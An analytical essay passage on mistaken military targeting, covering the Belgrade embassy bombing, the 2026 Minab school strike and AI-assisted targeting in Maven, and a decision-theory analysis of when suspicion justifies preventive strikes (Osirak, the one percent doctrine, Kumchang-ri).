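An intelligence officer whose job did not involve the target heard of it by chance. According to Tenet, the officer remembered seeing a few years earlier that the directorate was a block away from the chosen building. On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to confirm his memory. He did not manage to pass it on before leaving for a training course on the 6th, and he did not know that the directorate was on the bombing list.

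When he returned on the afternoon of Friday 7 May, he learned that the strike was due that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to on Tuesday. Another officer in Naples told him that the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters. The people in Europe later said they thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. Around midnight a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring at least 20 other people.

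At the start of the week the officer had evidence but did not know the deadline, and by Friday he had hardly any time to explain the evidence. His doubt also sounded minor, because he suspected an error of only one block and did not think the building was an embassy. But an error of one block is enough to make a bomb aimed at a single building hit the wrong one.

Tenet said that the officer raised his questions "very late in the process", but Pickering said that the officer had doubts early on. If Pickering is right, the officer's colleagues had more time to help him than Tenet suggested. The CIA's inspector general found that the officer's concerns had gone unheeded, The New York Times reported.

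### China's rejection of the American account

Pickering spoke in Beijing in June 1999. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* records that China found his explanation "anything but convincing" and refused to accept that the bombing was a mistake. China demanded a more thorough investigation and severe punishment for those responsible. The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and wounded and $28 million for the building, but the ministry's account still refers to the "so-called mistaken bombing".

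China had reasons to be suspicious. The United States had investigated itself, and the only target the CIA picked in the war had turned out to be the embassy of a country that opposed the war. The checks were not separate chances to catch the mistake, so their failing together is less unlikely than it seems. Once the new address was missing from the databases, every office that relied on them was bound to miss the embassy. It is still a coincidence that the wrong building was an embassy, but if the officer had mistakenly picked an ordinary office block, the same checks would have passed it, and few people abroad would have heard about the strike.

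Pickering argued that no conspirator could have arranged the errors, because they arose in different parts of the government, some as early as 1997. He added that the United States needed China's support at the Security Council to settle the Kosovo crisis. These are good arguments, and a mistake is much more likely than a deliberate attack. However, nearly all the detailed evidence for a mistake comes from the United States government, which carried out the bombing.

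### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during morning lessons. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval site of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base in one compound. Straight Arrow News reports that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance.

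Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the building as part of the military installation. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that coding to draw up coordinates without checking it against recent images.

Most of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from unnamed officials. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article that appeared in the Los Angeles Times, draws on interviews with several who were directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They said the site had operated openly as a school and that satellite images had shown new construction there for almost a decade. Anyone can check part of this against a commercially available image from 2018, which the article describes as showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.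 An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database. Planners used that database to choose targets, so they did not see the note.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials relied on a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. The fence and play markings were already there when the image was taken. The image may have been too coarse to show them, or nobody may have looked for a school in it.

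The planners were also in a hurry. NATO had struck about 900 targets in Yugoslavia in 78 days, and the United States hit more than 1,000 in Iran in the first 24 hours. Hamre told Congress in 1999 that the system for locating targets had worked 99.9 per cent of the time. At that rate, a list of 1,000 targets would be expected to include about one wrong building.

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and uses AI to help plan strikes. Officials told Bloomberg that it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the reason is unclear. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Decoder notes earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running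 inside Maven, had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the school was already misclassified when it was entered into Maven. None of these reports shows that an AI system mistook it for a base.

The specialists most likely to ask about a school did not look at the Minab site before the strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that in recent years American forces had used several sources of intelligence and specialist teams to study a target's civilian surroundings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had since cut most of those teams, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Officials cited by Bloomberg blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning, but they could not say whether a review by the team would have saved the school.

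### Warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

The most serious allegation, made to CNN by three unnamed people in July 2026, is that senior officers set aside alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform about old intelligence. Aydogan (2026), summarising CNN's report, adds that much of the information about the first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones until later. According to Straight Arrow News, two of CNN's sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike. American officials have neither confirmed nor denied this.

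CNN's sources and Bloomberg's agree about the analyst's lost note. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all of them are anonymous, so they may include the same people. Only CNN's sources support the claim that commanders bypassed explicit warnings. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a milder account, in which reviewers had only outdated information and little reason to doubt that the area was military. Both accounts could be true, because an officer could see a warning that a record was ten years old, not know what had changed, and assume that the site was still a Guard base.

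Putting mobile sites first made sense to planners worried about missing their targets, because a missile launcher may be gone by the next day. But a building's use can change even though its location doesn't, so planners worried about hitting civilians would have had good reason to recheck old records of fixed sites before the war.

### The death toll and the delayed review

Reports of the death toll still differ. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died. In early April the general prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156, comprising 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician. DeCamp (2026) reproduces this list in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. Bloomberg counts at least 123 children among more than 150 dead. Livingstone gives 168 as the minimum for everyone killed,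 so a count of children may have been repeated as a count of all the dead. The prosecutor's count is the easiest to check because he specified who the victims were, though he too is an Iranian official.

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the Minab school strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. Within a week, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible, according to three unnamed sources in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026).

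The same sources said that nobody had ordered the third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally re-examines all the imagery and other intelligence. It had not begun by early July. Central Command had also "locked down" what it learned from interviews with the people involved, and only a handful of officers could read it. If that is right, the restriction was keeping commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran from learning what caused the mistake.

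An American official, also unnamed, disagreed and told CNN that an independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, because it needed investigators with no connection to the strike. The inquiry's findings went to Central Command in April, and the delay since then was due to failures that went back years. It is reasonable to keep the agency that supplied the faulty record from judging its own work, but that does not explain why so few officers could see the interviews.

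The Pentagon had not published its report on the Iran school strike by mid-October 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who said officials planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in a published report that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The White House dismissed the work of the UN Human Rights Council as worthless.

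### Changes to American targeting

Central Command has nevertheless tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's September reporting. Analysts now use more public information about civilian activity near a target. The military and Palantir also made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian.

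A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many they miss. To find out, the military could add known schools and clinics to a practice list under false military labels and count how many the software flags. The new public information may matter more than the software, because if Maven had only the old record to examine, it would repeat the check that failed in Belgrade.

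Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative database. If it flags a school and nobody corrects the database entry, planners using other tools could put the school back on a target list. Staff who once wrongly assumed that Maven was checking for stale records may also now check even less themselves.

### Remedies and what they cost

More checks could help prevent mistakes like these, but they take time and people can learn to ignore them.

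An *expiry date* makes a record lapse unless somebody rechecks it. If CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon already had something similar, and commanders went ahead anyway. An expired record would have to block the strike until an analyst renews it or a commander signs for an exception. If each recheck takes two hours, 50 analysts would need a 40-hour week to recheck 1,000 targets. That may be impossible in the middle of a war, but a government that chooses when to start one can do the work beforehand.

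A record's age is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. Suppose 1,000 sites include two that have become schools, and 800 records, including those two, carry a warning that they are old. A warning then raises the chance that a site is a school only from 0.2 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and a busy officer will soon ignore such warnings. If software instead compares old and new images and flags only 40 sites that have changed, including both schools, each flagged site has a 5 per cent chance of being a school, and people can examine all 40 properly.

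Another remedy is to *attach dissents to the order*, along with the method behind each important claim. Hamre suggested describing in the file how analysts had located a target, with higher standards for city office blocks than for oil refineries, which are easy to recognise. In Belgrade, two lines would have been enough: that the officer had estimated the location from street numbers, and that a colleague placed the directorate a block away. But people add objections to protect themselves, and commanders stop reading them. Limiting attached dissents to specific facts that would change the target, with a note on how to check them, would keep the list short. Some of those facts could still expose a secret source to everyone who handles the order. In the Minab case, there was no order in 2019 to attach the analyst's note to, so it would have had to stay attached to the record of the site for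 seven years.

A *right to halt* would let anyone with specific contrary evidence suspend a strike until a senior officer has reviewed it. The officer who telephoned Naples had no such right, and his concerns never reached anyone who could have stopped the bombing. Most halts would be mistaken. But if only one in ten were justified, sparing an embassy would mean delaying nine sound strikes, and an office building will usually still be there the next night. Delay is much more harmful when the target is a missile launcher that may move or fire within the hour. A sensible rule would let a halt last a day or so for fixed sites and let commanders overrule it more quickly for mobile ones. It would also require a telephone line staffed at all times.

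The last remedy is to have a *named person vouch for the target* by signing a statement of what the building is, how analysts know, and when someone last looked. At Minab, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the coding, Central Command made the coordinates, some staff expected Maven to catch errors, and Palantir said the data were not its responsibility. Each could assume that checking was someone else's job. But a signature does little good if the signer has no time to check. An officer approving 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day has 36 seconds for each. Commanders would have to limit how many targets one person may approve, and either find more qualified people or strike fewer targets. Fear of blame may also make signers reject sound targets or hide mistakes they discover later.

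Most of these burdens arise because wars involve many targets and move quickly. A government considering a strike on one suspected weapons factory has only one record to renew and a few dissents to read, and it usually has weeks or months to do so. Clinton's advisers had less than two weeks between the embassy bombings and the strike on al-Shifa, but that was still enough time to put McCarthy's doubts and the sample's uncertain origin on the page that went to the president.

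## How probable a suspicion must be before acting

Suppose every doubt reaches the president, and he is told there is a 40 per cent chance that a factory makes nerve agent. He still has to decide whether that is enough to justify a strike. That depends on how much harm a real weapons plant could do if left alone, how much of that harm bombing could prevent, and how much damage the strike would do, especially if the factory turned out to be harmless.

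### Deriving the action threshold

The calculation needs five quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the site is real.
- *L* is the harm to expect if the site is real and the government leaves it alone.
- *e* is the share of that harm that a strike removes, so 1 means all of it.
- *C* is the cost of any strike, whatever the site turns out to be. It includes retaliation, lost aircraft and the people killed in the building.
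- *W* is the added harm of hitting a harmless site, such as the loss of its medicines and of the attacker's credibility.

If the government leaves the site alone, the expected harm is pL. If it strikes, it pays C for certain. There is a probability p that the site is real, in which case the strike leaves (1 − e)L of the harm in place. There is a probability 1 − p that the site is harmless, in which case the strike does the added harm W. Striking is therefore the less harmful choice when:

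C + p(1 − e)L + (1 − p)W < pL

Moving every term with p to one side gives the action threshold:

p > (C + W) / (eL + W)

Only the ratios between the harms matter, so the unit can be anything. Let L be 100, C 5 and W 15, which makes a mistaken strike a fifth as bad as an undisturbed weapons programme. The threshold is 17 per cent (20/115) if a strike would remove the whole danger, 44 per cent (20/45) if it would remove 30 per cent of the danger, and 100 per cent (20/20) if it would remove only 5 per cent. In the last case, the strike would prevent 5 units of harm and cause 5, so even a government that was certain about the site would gain nothing by striking.

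Changing one of the other inputs at a time shows how sensitive the threshold is:

| Inputs | e = 1 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 100, C = 5, W = 15 | 17% | 44% | 100% |
| L raised to 1,000 | 2% | 6% | 31% |
| C raised to 20 | 30% | 78% | never |
| W raised to 60 | 41% | 72% | 100% |

"Never" means that the strike would cost more than it prevented even if the site were certainly real.

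With the original inputs, a president should bomb the factory with a 40 per cent chance of being a weapons site if one raid would end the danger, but not if the owners could rebuild most of it. Two advisers can therefore agree about the intelligence and still give opposite advice, because one is more confident that bombing would work. The analysts' level of certainty is only one of the five numbers a leader needs to make the decision.

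The formula compares striking now with leaving the site alone. A government that can wait for better evidence has a third option, which often raises the probability needed to justify striking now.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Vice-President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan a few weeks before the September attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind describes the briefing in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview of the same title. By his account, Cheney said that the government had to treat even a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear bomb "as a certainty, in terms of our response", and that the point was not "finding a preponderance of evidence".

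On a sympathetic reading, L was enormous. If C and W are unchanged and the strike works perfectly, the threshold falls to 1 per cent when L reaches 1,985, about 130 times the added harm of hitting a harmless site. Somebody who thinks a nuclear explosion in New York would be that much worse than bombing a harmless factory can act on a 1 per cent suspicion without making a logical error.

Cheney's words, taken literally, go further. Treating a suspicion as a certainty sets p at 1, which removes W from the calculation because a site that is certainly real cannot be harmless. With the original L of 100, the government would strike on a 1 per cent suspicion, although the expected harm is almost 20 from striking the site and 1 from leaving it alone. Suskind complained in The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* that the rule separated analysis from action and made "mere suspicion" the standard.

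Cheney spoke of a response, which need not be a bombing. Suppose that detaining and questioning a few scientists has a C of 0.2 and a W of 0.1, and would remove 30 per cent of the danger. The threshold for doing that is 1 per cent even when L is only 100. The doctrine is quite sensible as a rule for deciding which leads to follow up, but applying it to air strikes requires three further assumptions.

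It assumes that a strike removes all of the danger. If a strike removes only 30 per cent, L has to be about 6,600 before a 1 per cent suspicion is enough to justify it, and if it removes 5 per cent, L has to be 39,700.

It also assumes that strikes do little harm compared with the disaster they are meant to prevent. But a strike might cause a disaster of the same size, for example by starting a war with a state that has other weapons. Anyone who insists on taking a 1 per cent chance of disaster seriously must also take seriously a 1 per cent chance that the strike causes one. If there is such a chance, C grows along with L, and the threshold can never fall below 1 per cent, however terrible the weapon. If the strike also removes only 30 per cent of the danger, that minimum rises to 3.3 per cent.

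The third assumption is that few sites would qualify. If there were 100 sites, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being real, on average one would be real, and there would be a 37 per cent chance that none was. A government that bombed all 100 would cause 500 units of harm through the strikes themselves and, on average, another 1,485 by hitting 99 harmless sites. With L at 100 and strikes that work perfectly, it would do 1,985 units of harm to prevent 100. The true total would probably be higher, because the harm from mistaken strikes is likely to grow faster than their number. After the first twenty, the attacker would have few allies left, and several governments that previously had no interest in nuclear weapons would want them.

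Analysts would also have to distinguish a 1 per cent suspicion from a 0.1 per cent suspicion, which hardly anybody can do. One per cent is the bottom of the "almost no chance" range on ODNI's scale. If the true figure for each site were 0.1 per cent, there would be a 90 per cent chance that all 100 sites were harmless.

The Bush administration did not bomb everything with a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that nearly anything has such a chance, and concludes that the doctrine was a justification for ignoring unwanted analysis. That motive is hard to prove, but the point about probability holds without it. If almost every site passes the test, a government must be choosing which ones to attack on some basis other than evidence.

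### The strike on Osirak

The inputs for a real strike are harder to obtain, and e is perhaps the hardest. People who believe that preventive strikes work usually cite Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had never operated. Eight Israeli F-16s bombed it in less than two minutes on 7 June 1981, and Israel lost nobody. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* records that Cheney, defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making "our job easier".

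Israel had grounds for alarm. In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase of the French reactors the first actual step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Iraq had originally wanted a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and sold it a research reactor much less suited to that purpose.

Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make each year differed widely. The Israeli estimate was about 8 kilograms, the French about 4, the Iraqi about 2 and the CIA's about 1. A very sophisticated bomb needs 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have had enough for one in less than eight months by the Israeli estimate and in five years by the CIA's. The Congressional Research Service thought it would most likely take 10 to 30 years to make enough. The CIA added that a blanket of uranium around the core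 could raise output to 10 kilograms a year, but strongly doubted that Iraq could build the blanket unnoticed.

Iraq would also have had to cheat in front of French technicians, who worked at the reactor every day, and IAEA inspectors, who were to come as often as every two weeks. Reiter writes that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used up extra fuel, which only France supplied. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and others argued that Iraq could evade the inspectors, and Iraq had shut them out for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. But some French technicians stayed throughout, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Reiter seems right that large-scale cheating would have been very difficult at this reactor.

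Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, later used new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the programme. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she concludes that Iraq wanted to use Osirak to learn what it would need to know if it ever obtained a better, uninspected reactor, and did not plan to make its plutonium at Osirak itself.

Whether Osirak was a "real" weapons site depends on how strictly the term is defined, and the definition affects e as well as p. Suppose, again using invented figures, that there was a 10 per cent chance that the reactor itself would have supplied a bomb. Destroying it would have removed that danger entirely, so the threshold is 17 per cent, and the case for a strike fails. Now suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that the reactor served a longer-term interest in nuclear weapons. Destroying one training reactor might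 remove a tenth of that danger, so the threshold is 80 per cent, and the case fails again. A leader who combines the 70 per cent chance under the loose definition with the 17 per cent threshold under the strict one will wrongly think the case is overwhelming. This mistake is easy to make in a meeting, because people use "weapons site" in both senses.

### Resolution 487

Twelve days after Israel's raid, the UN Security Council strongly condemned it in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council noted that Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspection, and that the IAEA had found its safeguards satisfactorily applied there. It called on Israel, which had not joined the treaty, to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, and considered Iraq entitled to redress. All 15 Council members, including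 the United States, voted for the resolution.

The resolution contains no sanctions, so the immediate diplomatic harm to Israel was modest. The Council also worried about harm to all states, calling the attack a serious threat to the entire safeguards regime. If a state accepts inspectors, passes their inspections and is bombed anyway, other states may see less reason to let inspectors in. This wider harm belongs in C or W, but an attacker that counts only its own losses will leave it out.

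Iraq's reaction partly confirmed the worry. According to Reiter, the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the treaty so that Iraq could learn how to deceive the inspectors. The inspectors kept confirming that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere.

### Whether the raid bought decisive time

Those who call the raid a success note that Saddam had no nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that sanctions and inspectors kept him from getting one after his defeat in 1991. Kenneth Pollack, a former official of the National Security Council, argued that the raid delayed Iraq just long enough to stop it from ever having a bomb. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best, argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to give up on plutonium and enrich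 uranium instead, which caused supply and engineering problems it never overcame.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, accepts part of this. She finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but also that it triggered a new, covert weapons programme. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, she finds, Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Jeffrey Fields, writing for USC Dornsife, quotes her describing Iraq's effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". Reiter, who wrote before her, thought it an overstatement to say that the programme began only after the raid, but he agrees that Saddam became much more committed to it. Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and eventually put him in charge of the programme.

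Reiter says Iraq's programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Those figures need caution because much of the detailed testimony about the programme comes from Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom Saddam's son-in-law called a professional liar. The evidence that the programme grew is stronger than the evidence for how much it grew.

Reiter argues that Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991 even without the raid, because inspectors would have stopped it from making plutonium at Osirak and its engineers had still not worked out how to build a warhead. If he is right, Pollack has credited the raid with something that would have happened anyway. After the raid, however, Iraq had one working centrifuge by August 1990 and plans for 1,000. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that it would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

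The 1991 war interrupted all this, but it should not be counted as an effect of the raid, because Saddam caused it by invading Kuwait. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, which uses the Israeli name for the raid, notes that without the war the programme might have produced the very deterrent that Israel thought it had prevented. Israel could fairly reply that delay is worthwhile because something may interrupt the programme in the meantime, as the war did. But nobody could have known in 1981 that this would happen, so an estimate of e has to include the futures in which Saddam stays out of Kuwait and finishes his bomb.

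Suppose a hostile state would get the bomb in ten years if left alone, and the government is planning for the next twenty, so it faces ten years of danger. A raid that delays the bomb by three years removes three of those ten, so e is 0.3. A raid that frightens the ruler into finishing two years early adds two years of danger, so e is −0.2. The second raid would make things worse even if the site were certainly real, so no probability can justify it.

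Braut-Hegghammer suggests in the Belfer Center brief that the result of a strike depends on how far the programme has advanced. A state with a single research reactor may find it too expensive to start again, and may not find another supplier. A state that has mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel can rebuild quickly, and a raid strengthens the case of those who want a bomb. In 2011 she gave Iran as an example, fourteen years before Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

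A strike is likely to be most effective against a young programme, when there is hardly any evidence yet that it is for weapons. By the time the evidence is good, e may have fallen so far that the threshold has risen above the probability the evidence supports. This could be a reason to strike early on weak evidence, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but an early strike does not guarantee a high e. Iraq's programme was young, and the raid still seems to have made its ruler keener on a bomb.

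### When the rival knows the threshold

The probability p, treated so far as a fact about the site for analysts to discover, also depends on what the rival expects the government to do. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) builds a mathematical model of preventive war around this idea. Earlier models mostly took shifts in the balance of power as given, as when one economy outgrows another. In this model, a state chooses to invest in a weapon, which costs money immediately but adds to its power only later, and its adversary can attack in the meantime.

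If a state's adversary can see everything it does, the two stay at peace, no matter how powerful the weapon would be. If the weapon would shift power a lot relative to the losses from a war, the adversary can credibly threaten to attack as soon as work starts. The state knows it would lose its investment, so it never begins.

This arrangement fails when a state can build the weapon in secret. A state that might escape detection is tempted to build it and reveal it only when it is too late for anyone to stop it. Its adversary knows about the temptation and may attack without conclusive evidence.

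A simplified version, in which the rival sees nothing, shows how this affects the threshold. If the rival were certain to build, the government would strike, but if the government were certain to strike, the rival would not build. If the rival never built, the government would have no reason to strike, and the rival could then build safely. The only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable, with the rival building just often enough that p equals the action threshold and the government is indifferent between striking and not striking. If the threshold is 17 per cent, the rival builds 17 per cent of the time, and about five strikes in six hit sites where nothing is being built.

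The full model allows for partial information but shows the same tendency. As the political scientist David Lake summarised it in a reply to the pair on the international politics blog The Duck of Minerva, preventive war becomes more likely, and more likely to be mistaken, when the attacker would lose little by fighting, when war would be effective, and when the attacker knows little about the other side's programme. A powerful state with precise weapons and poor intelligence is therefore especially prone to this mistake.

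Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which they call the "paradigmatic application" of the one percent doctrine. After September 2001 the Bush administration was more afraid of an Iraqi bomb, which it thought Saddam might give to terrorists, and less confident that its agencies would detect one in time. It also expected an easy victory. North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but it could have devastated South Korea with ordinary artillery, so C was far higher. By the same reasoning, Debs and Monteiro opposed attacking Iran. They thought the costs would be high, the programme would survive and perhaps intensify, and the United States and Israel could deter a nuclear-armed Iran.

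They stress that showing an invasion to be rational does not amount to endorsing it. The model also may not describe governments well. *Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a different model, in which states have to estimate coming shifts in power from past and present capabilities. War still occurs, but less often than in models that assume states can foresee such shifts. Lake doubts that uncertainty had much to do with the Iraq war, since nearly everyone in the administration was convinced that Saddam was developing banned weapons. For them p was already close to 1, and the first model cannot explain why.

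### Objections to the calculation

Most of these numbers are guesses, and L is the least reliable. Cheney thought a terrorist bomb would justify almost any response. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, quotes the political scientist John Mueller as saying that the spread of nuclear weapons so far has had "remarkably limited, perhaps even imperceptible, consequences". If L is 1,000 on Cheney's view and 30 on Mueller's, and a strike would remove 30 per cent of the danger, the threshold is 6 per cent for Cheney and 83 per cent for Mueller. Almost any suspicion worth discussing falls between those figures, so the formula cannot settle their dispute.

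A government that wants a war can also choose inputs that justify one. Lake accuses the Bush administration of something close to this, because it judged the effectiveness of invading Iraq purely by whether Saddam would fall and left out the cost of governing the country afterwards. He suspects the omission was deliberate, since a realistic estimate would have reduced public support for the war. If a realistic C is 60 and officials enter 5, the threshold for a perfectly effective attack drops from 65 per cent to 17, without any change to the intelligence. Inquiries after a failed war tend to concentrate on how analysts arrived at p, but a government can get its way just as easily by adjusting C or e, which no intelligence agency has to sign off on.

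The threshold also depends on whose harm counts. The al-Shifa factory reportedly made more than half of Sudan's medicines, and the people who went without them were Sudanese, not American. Suppose a similar strike would remove 30 per cent of a danger of 100, with C at 5. If W covers only embarrassment in Washington, it might be 1, and the threshold is 19 per cent. If W also covers harm to Sudanese patients, it might be 40, and the threshold is 64 per cent. The illustrative probability of 46 per cent from the soil sample is above the first threshold but well below the second.

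Some people would reject even the second calculation. They think it is wrong to kill people on a suspicion, whatever the totals, because the people killed have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack and get no benefit from the risk they bear. A larger W can represent part of this view, but the formula trades every harm against every other, so it cannot represent an absolute prohibition.

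The usual reply is that a leader who refuses to use numbers makes the same trade-offs without seeing them. If the president with the 40 per cent factory wants to minimise harm, C is still 5, W is still 15, and a strike would remove 30 per cent of the danger, his decision implies a judgment about how dangerous a weapons plant is. If he strikes, he must think that leaving one undisturbed would cause at least 117 units of harm, nearly eight times the added harm of hitting a harmless factory. If he holds back, he must think it would cause less, even if he has never thought about the ratio.

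The same method can explain Bush's decision about al-Kibar in 2007. His CIA director had no real doubt that the reactor was for weapons, and when p is close to 1, the rule is to strike if eL is greater than C. Bush refused to strike, acting as though eL, the benefit of an American attack, was smaller than C. That fits his worry about attacking another Muslim country. Israel was just as sure about the reactor but judged L to be much higher. Because the two governments disagreed about L and C, better intelligence on the reactor's purpose would hardly have narrowed their disagreement.

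This reply is convincing against people who think that avoiding numbers keeps them neutral. But it does not make the guesses any better, and "44 per cent" can make a guess look more reliable than it is. Ranges convey the uncertainty more honestly and show which disagreements matter. Suppose analysts put p at about 50 per cent, and engineers think a strike would remove between 10 and 30 per cent of the danger, which puts the threshold between 44 and 80 per cent. If another report raised p to 60, the president still would not know whether p exceeded the threshold. He would do better to ask the engineers how quickly the owners could rebuild.

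## Inspecting or waiting instead of striking

The engineers may need weeks to answer, and a president who can wait that long can also wait for better evidence about the site itself. Waiting makes sense if the new evidence could change his decision and will be available before the danger arrives.

### What an inspection is worth

In this example, the same factory has a 40 per cent chance of making nerve agent. As before, an undisturbed weapons plant does 100 units of harm, any strike does 5, and hitting a harmless site adds 15. If a strike would this time remove 80 per cent of the danger, the action threshold is 21 per cent, so a president who can only bomb or do nothing should bomb.

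Suppose inspectors could visit within a month. They would find weapons work at 80 per cent of the sites where it was happening and would never raise a false alarm. The president would bomb if they found weapons work and otherwise leave the factory alone.

| Choice | Harm if real | Harm if harmless | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 25 | 20 | 22 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Inspect first | 40 | 0 | 16 |

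The 40 in the last row is the average harm when the plant is real. Inspectors find a real plant four times in five, and the strike that follows leaves 25 units of harm. They miss it one time in five, which leaves all 100. After a clean inspection there is still a 12 per cent chance that the plant is real, which is below the threshold for a strike.

Inspecting first lowers the expected harm from 22 to 16, and the difference of 6 is the *value of information*. Sparing harmless factories prevents 12 units of expected harm, but missing some real weapons factories adds 6.

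Delay can cancel this gain because, if the factory is real, its owners might move the nerve agent during the month, before a strike. In this example, inspecting first is still better as long as the chance of such a move is below 25 per cent.

An inspection is useful only if its result could change the president's decision. If he had started out 95 per cent sure, a clean report would have lowered his confidence to 79 per cent, still far above the threshold, and he would still have bombed the factory, only a month later.

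### Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 The New York Times reported that American intelligence had found a huge underground complex in North Korea, where thousands of people were digging. The site was at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from Yongbyon. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. American officials suspected that it was building a secret reactor or reprocessing plant at the site. In November the American envoy, Charles Kartman, said there was "compelling evidence" that the site was nuclear, but Washington soon softened that claim.

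North Korea denied the charge and demanded $300 million to allow an inspection. After months of talks, it agreed in March 1999 to let Americans visit the site more than once. At about the same time, the United States promised food aid and help with growing potatoes. Officials denied that the aid was payment for access, which is hard to believe given the timing.

An American team went in that May and found a large, unfinished and empty set of tunnels. The State Department concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor like the one at Yongbyon, and poorly designed for reprocessing. It could not rule out another nuclear use, and said the site might house a reprocessing plant if substantially modified. A second team returned in May 2000 and found nothing to change this conclusion.

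Nine months passed between the newspaper report and the first visit, enough time for North Korea to remove a good deal of equipment. But it could not easily have disguised the dimensions of the tunnels, which were the evidence against a reactor there. The visits could not show what the builders had planned before the site was publicized. North Korea may have given up on a nuclear plant because the Americans had seen the digging. Even so, bombing Kumchang-ri would have risked a war on the Korean peninsula to destroy empty tunnels.

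The inspection covered only one mountain, and the empty tunnels there did not prove that North Korea was being honest. The country was meanwhile acquiring centrifuge technology from Pakistan for a secret enrichment programme, and the United States confronted it about the programme in 2002.

### Barzah

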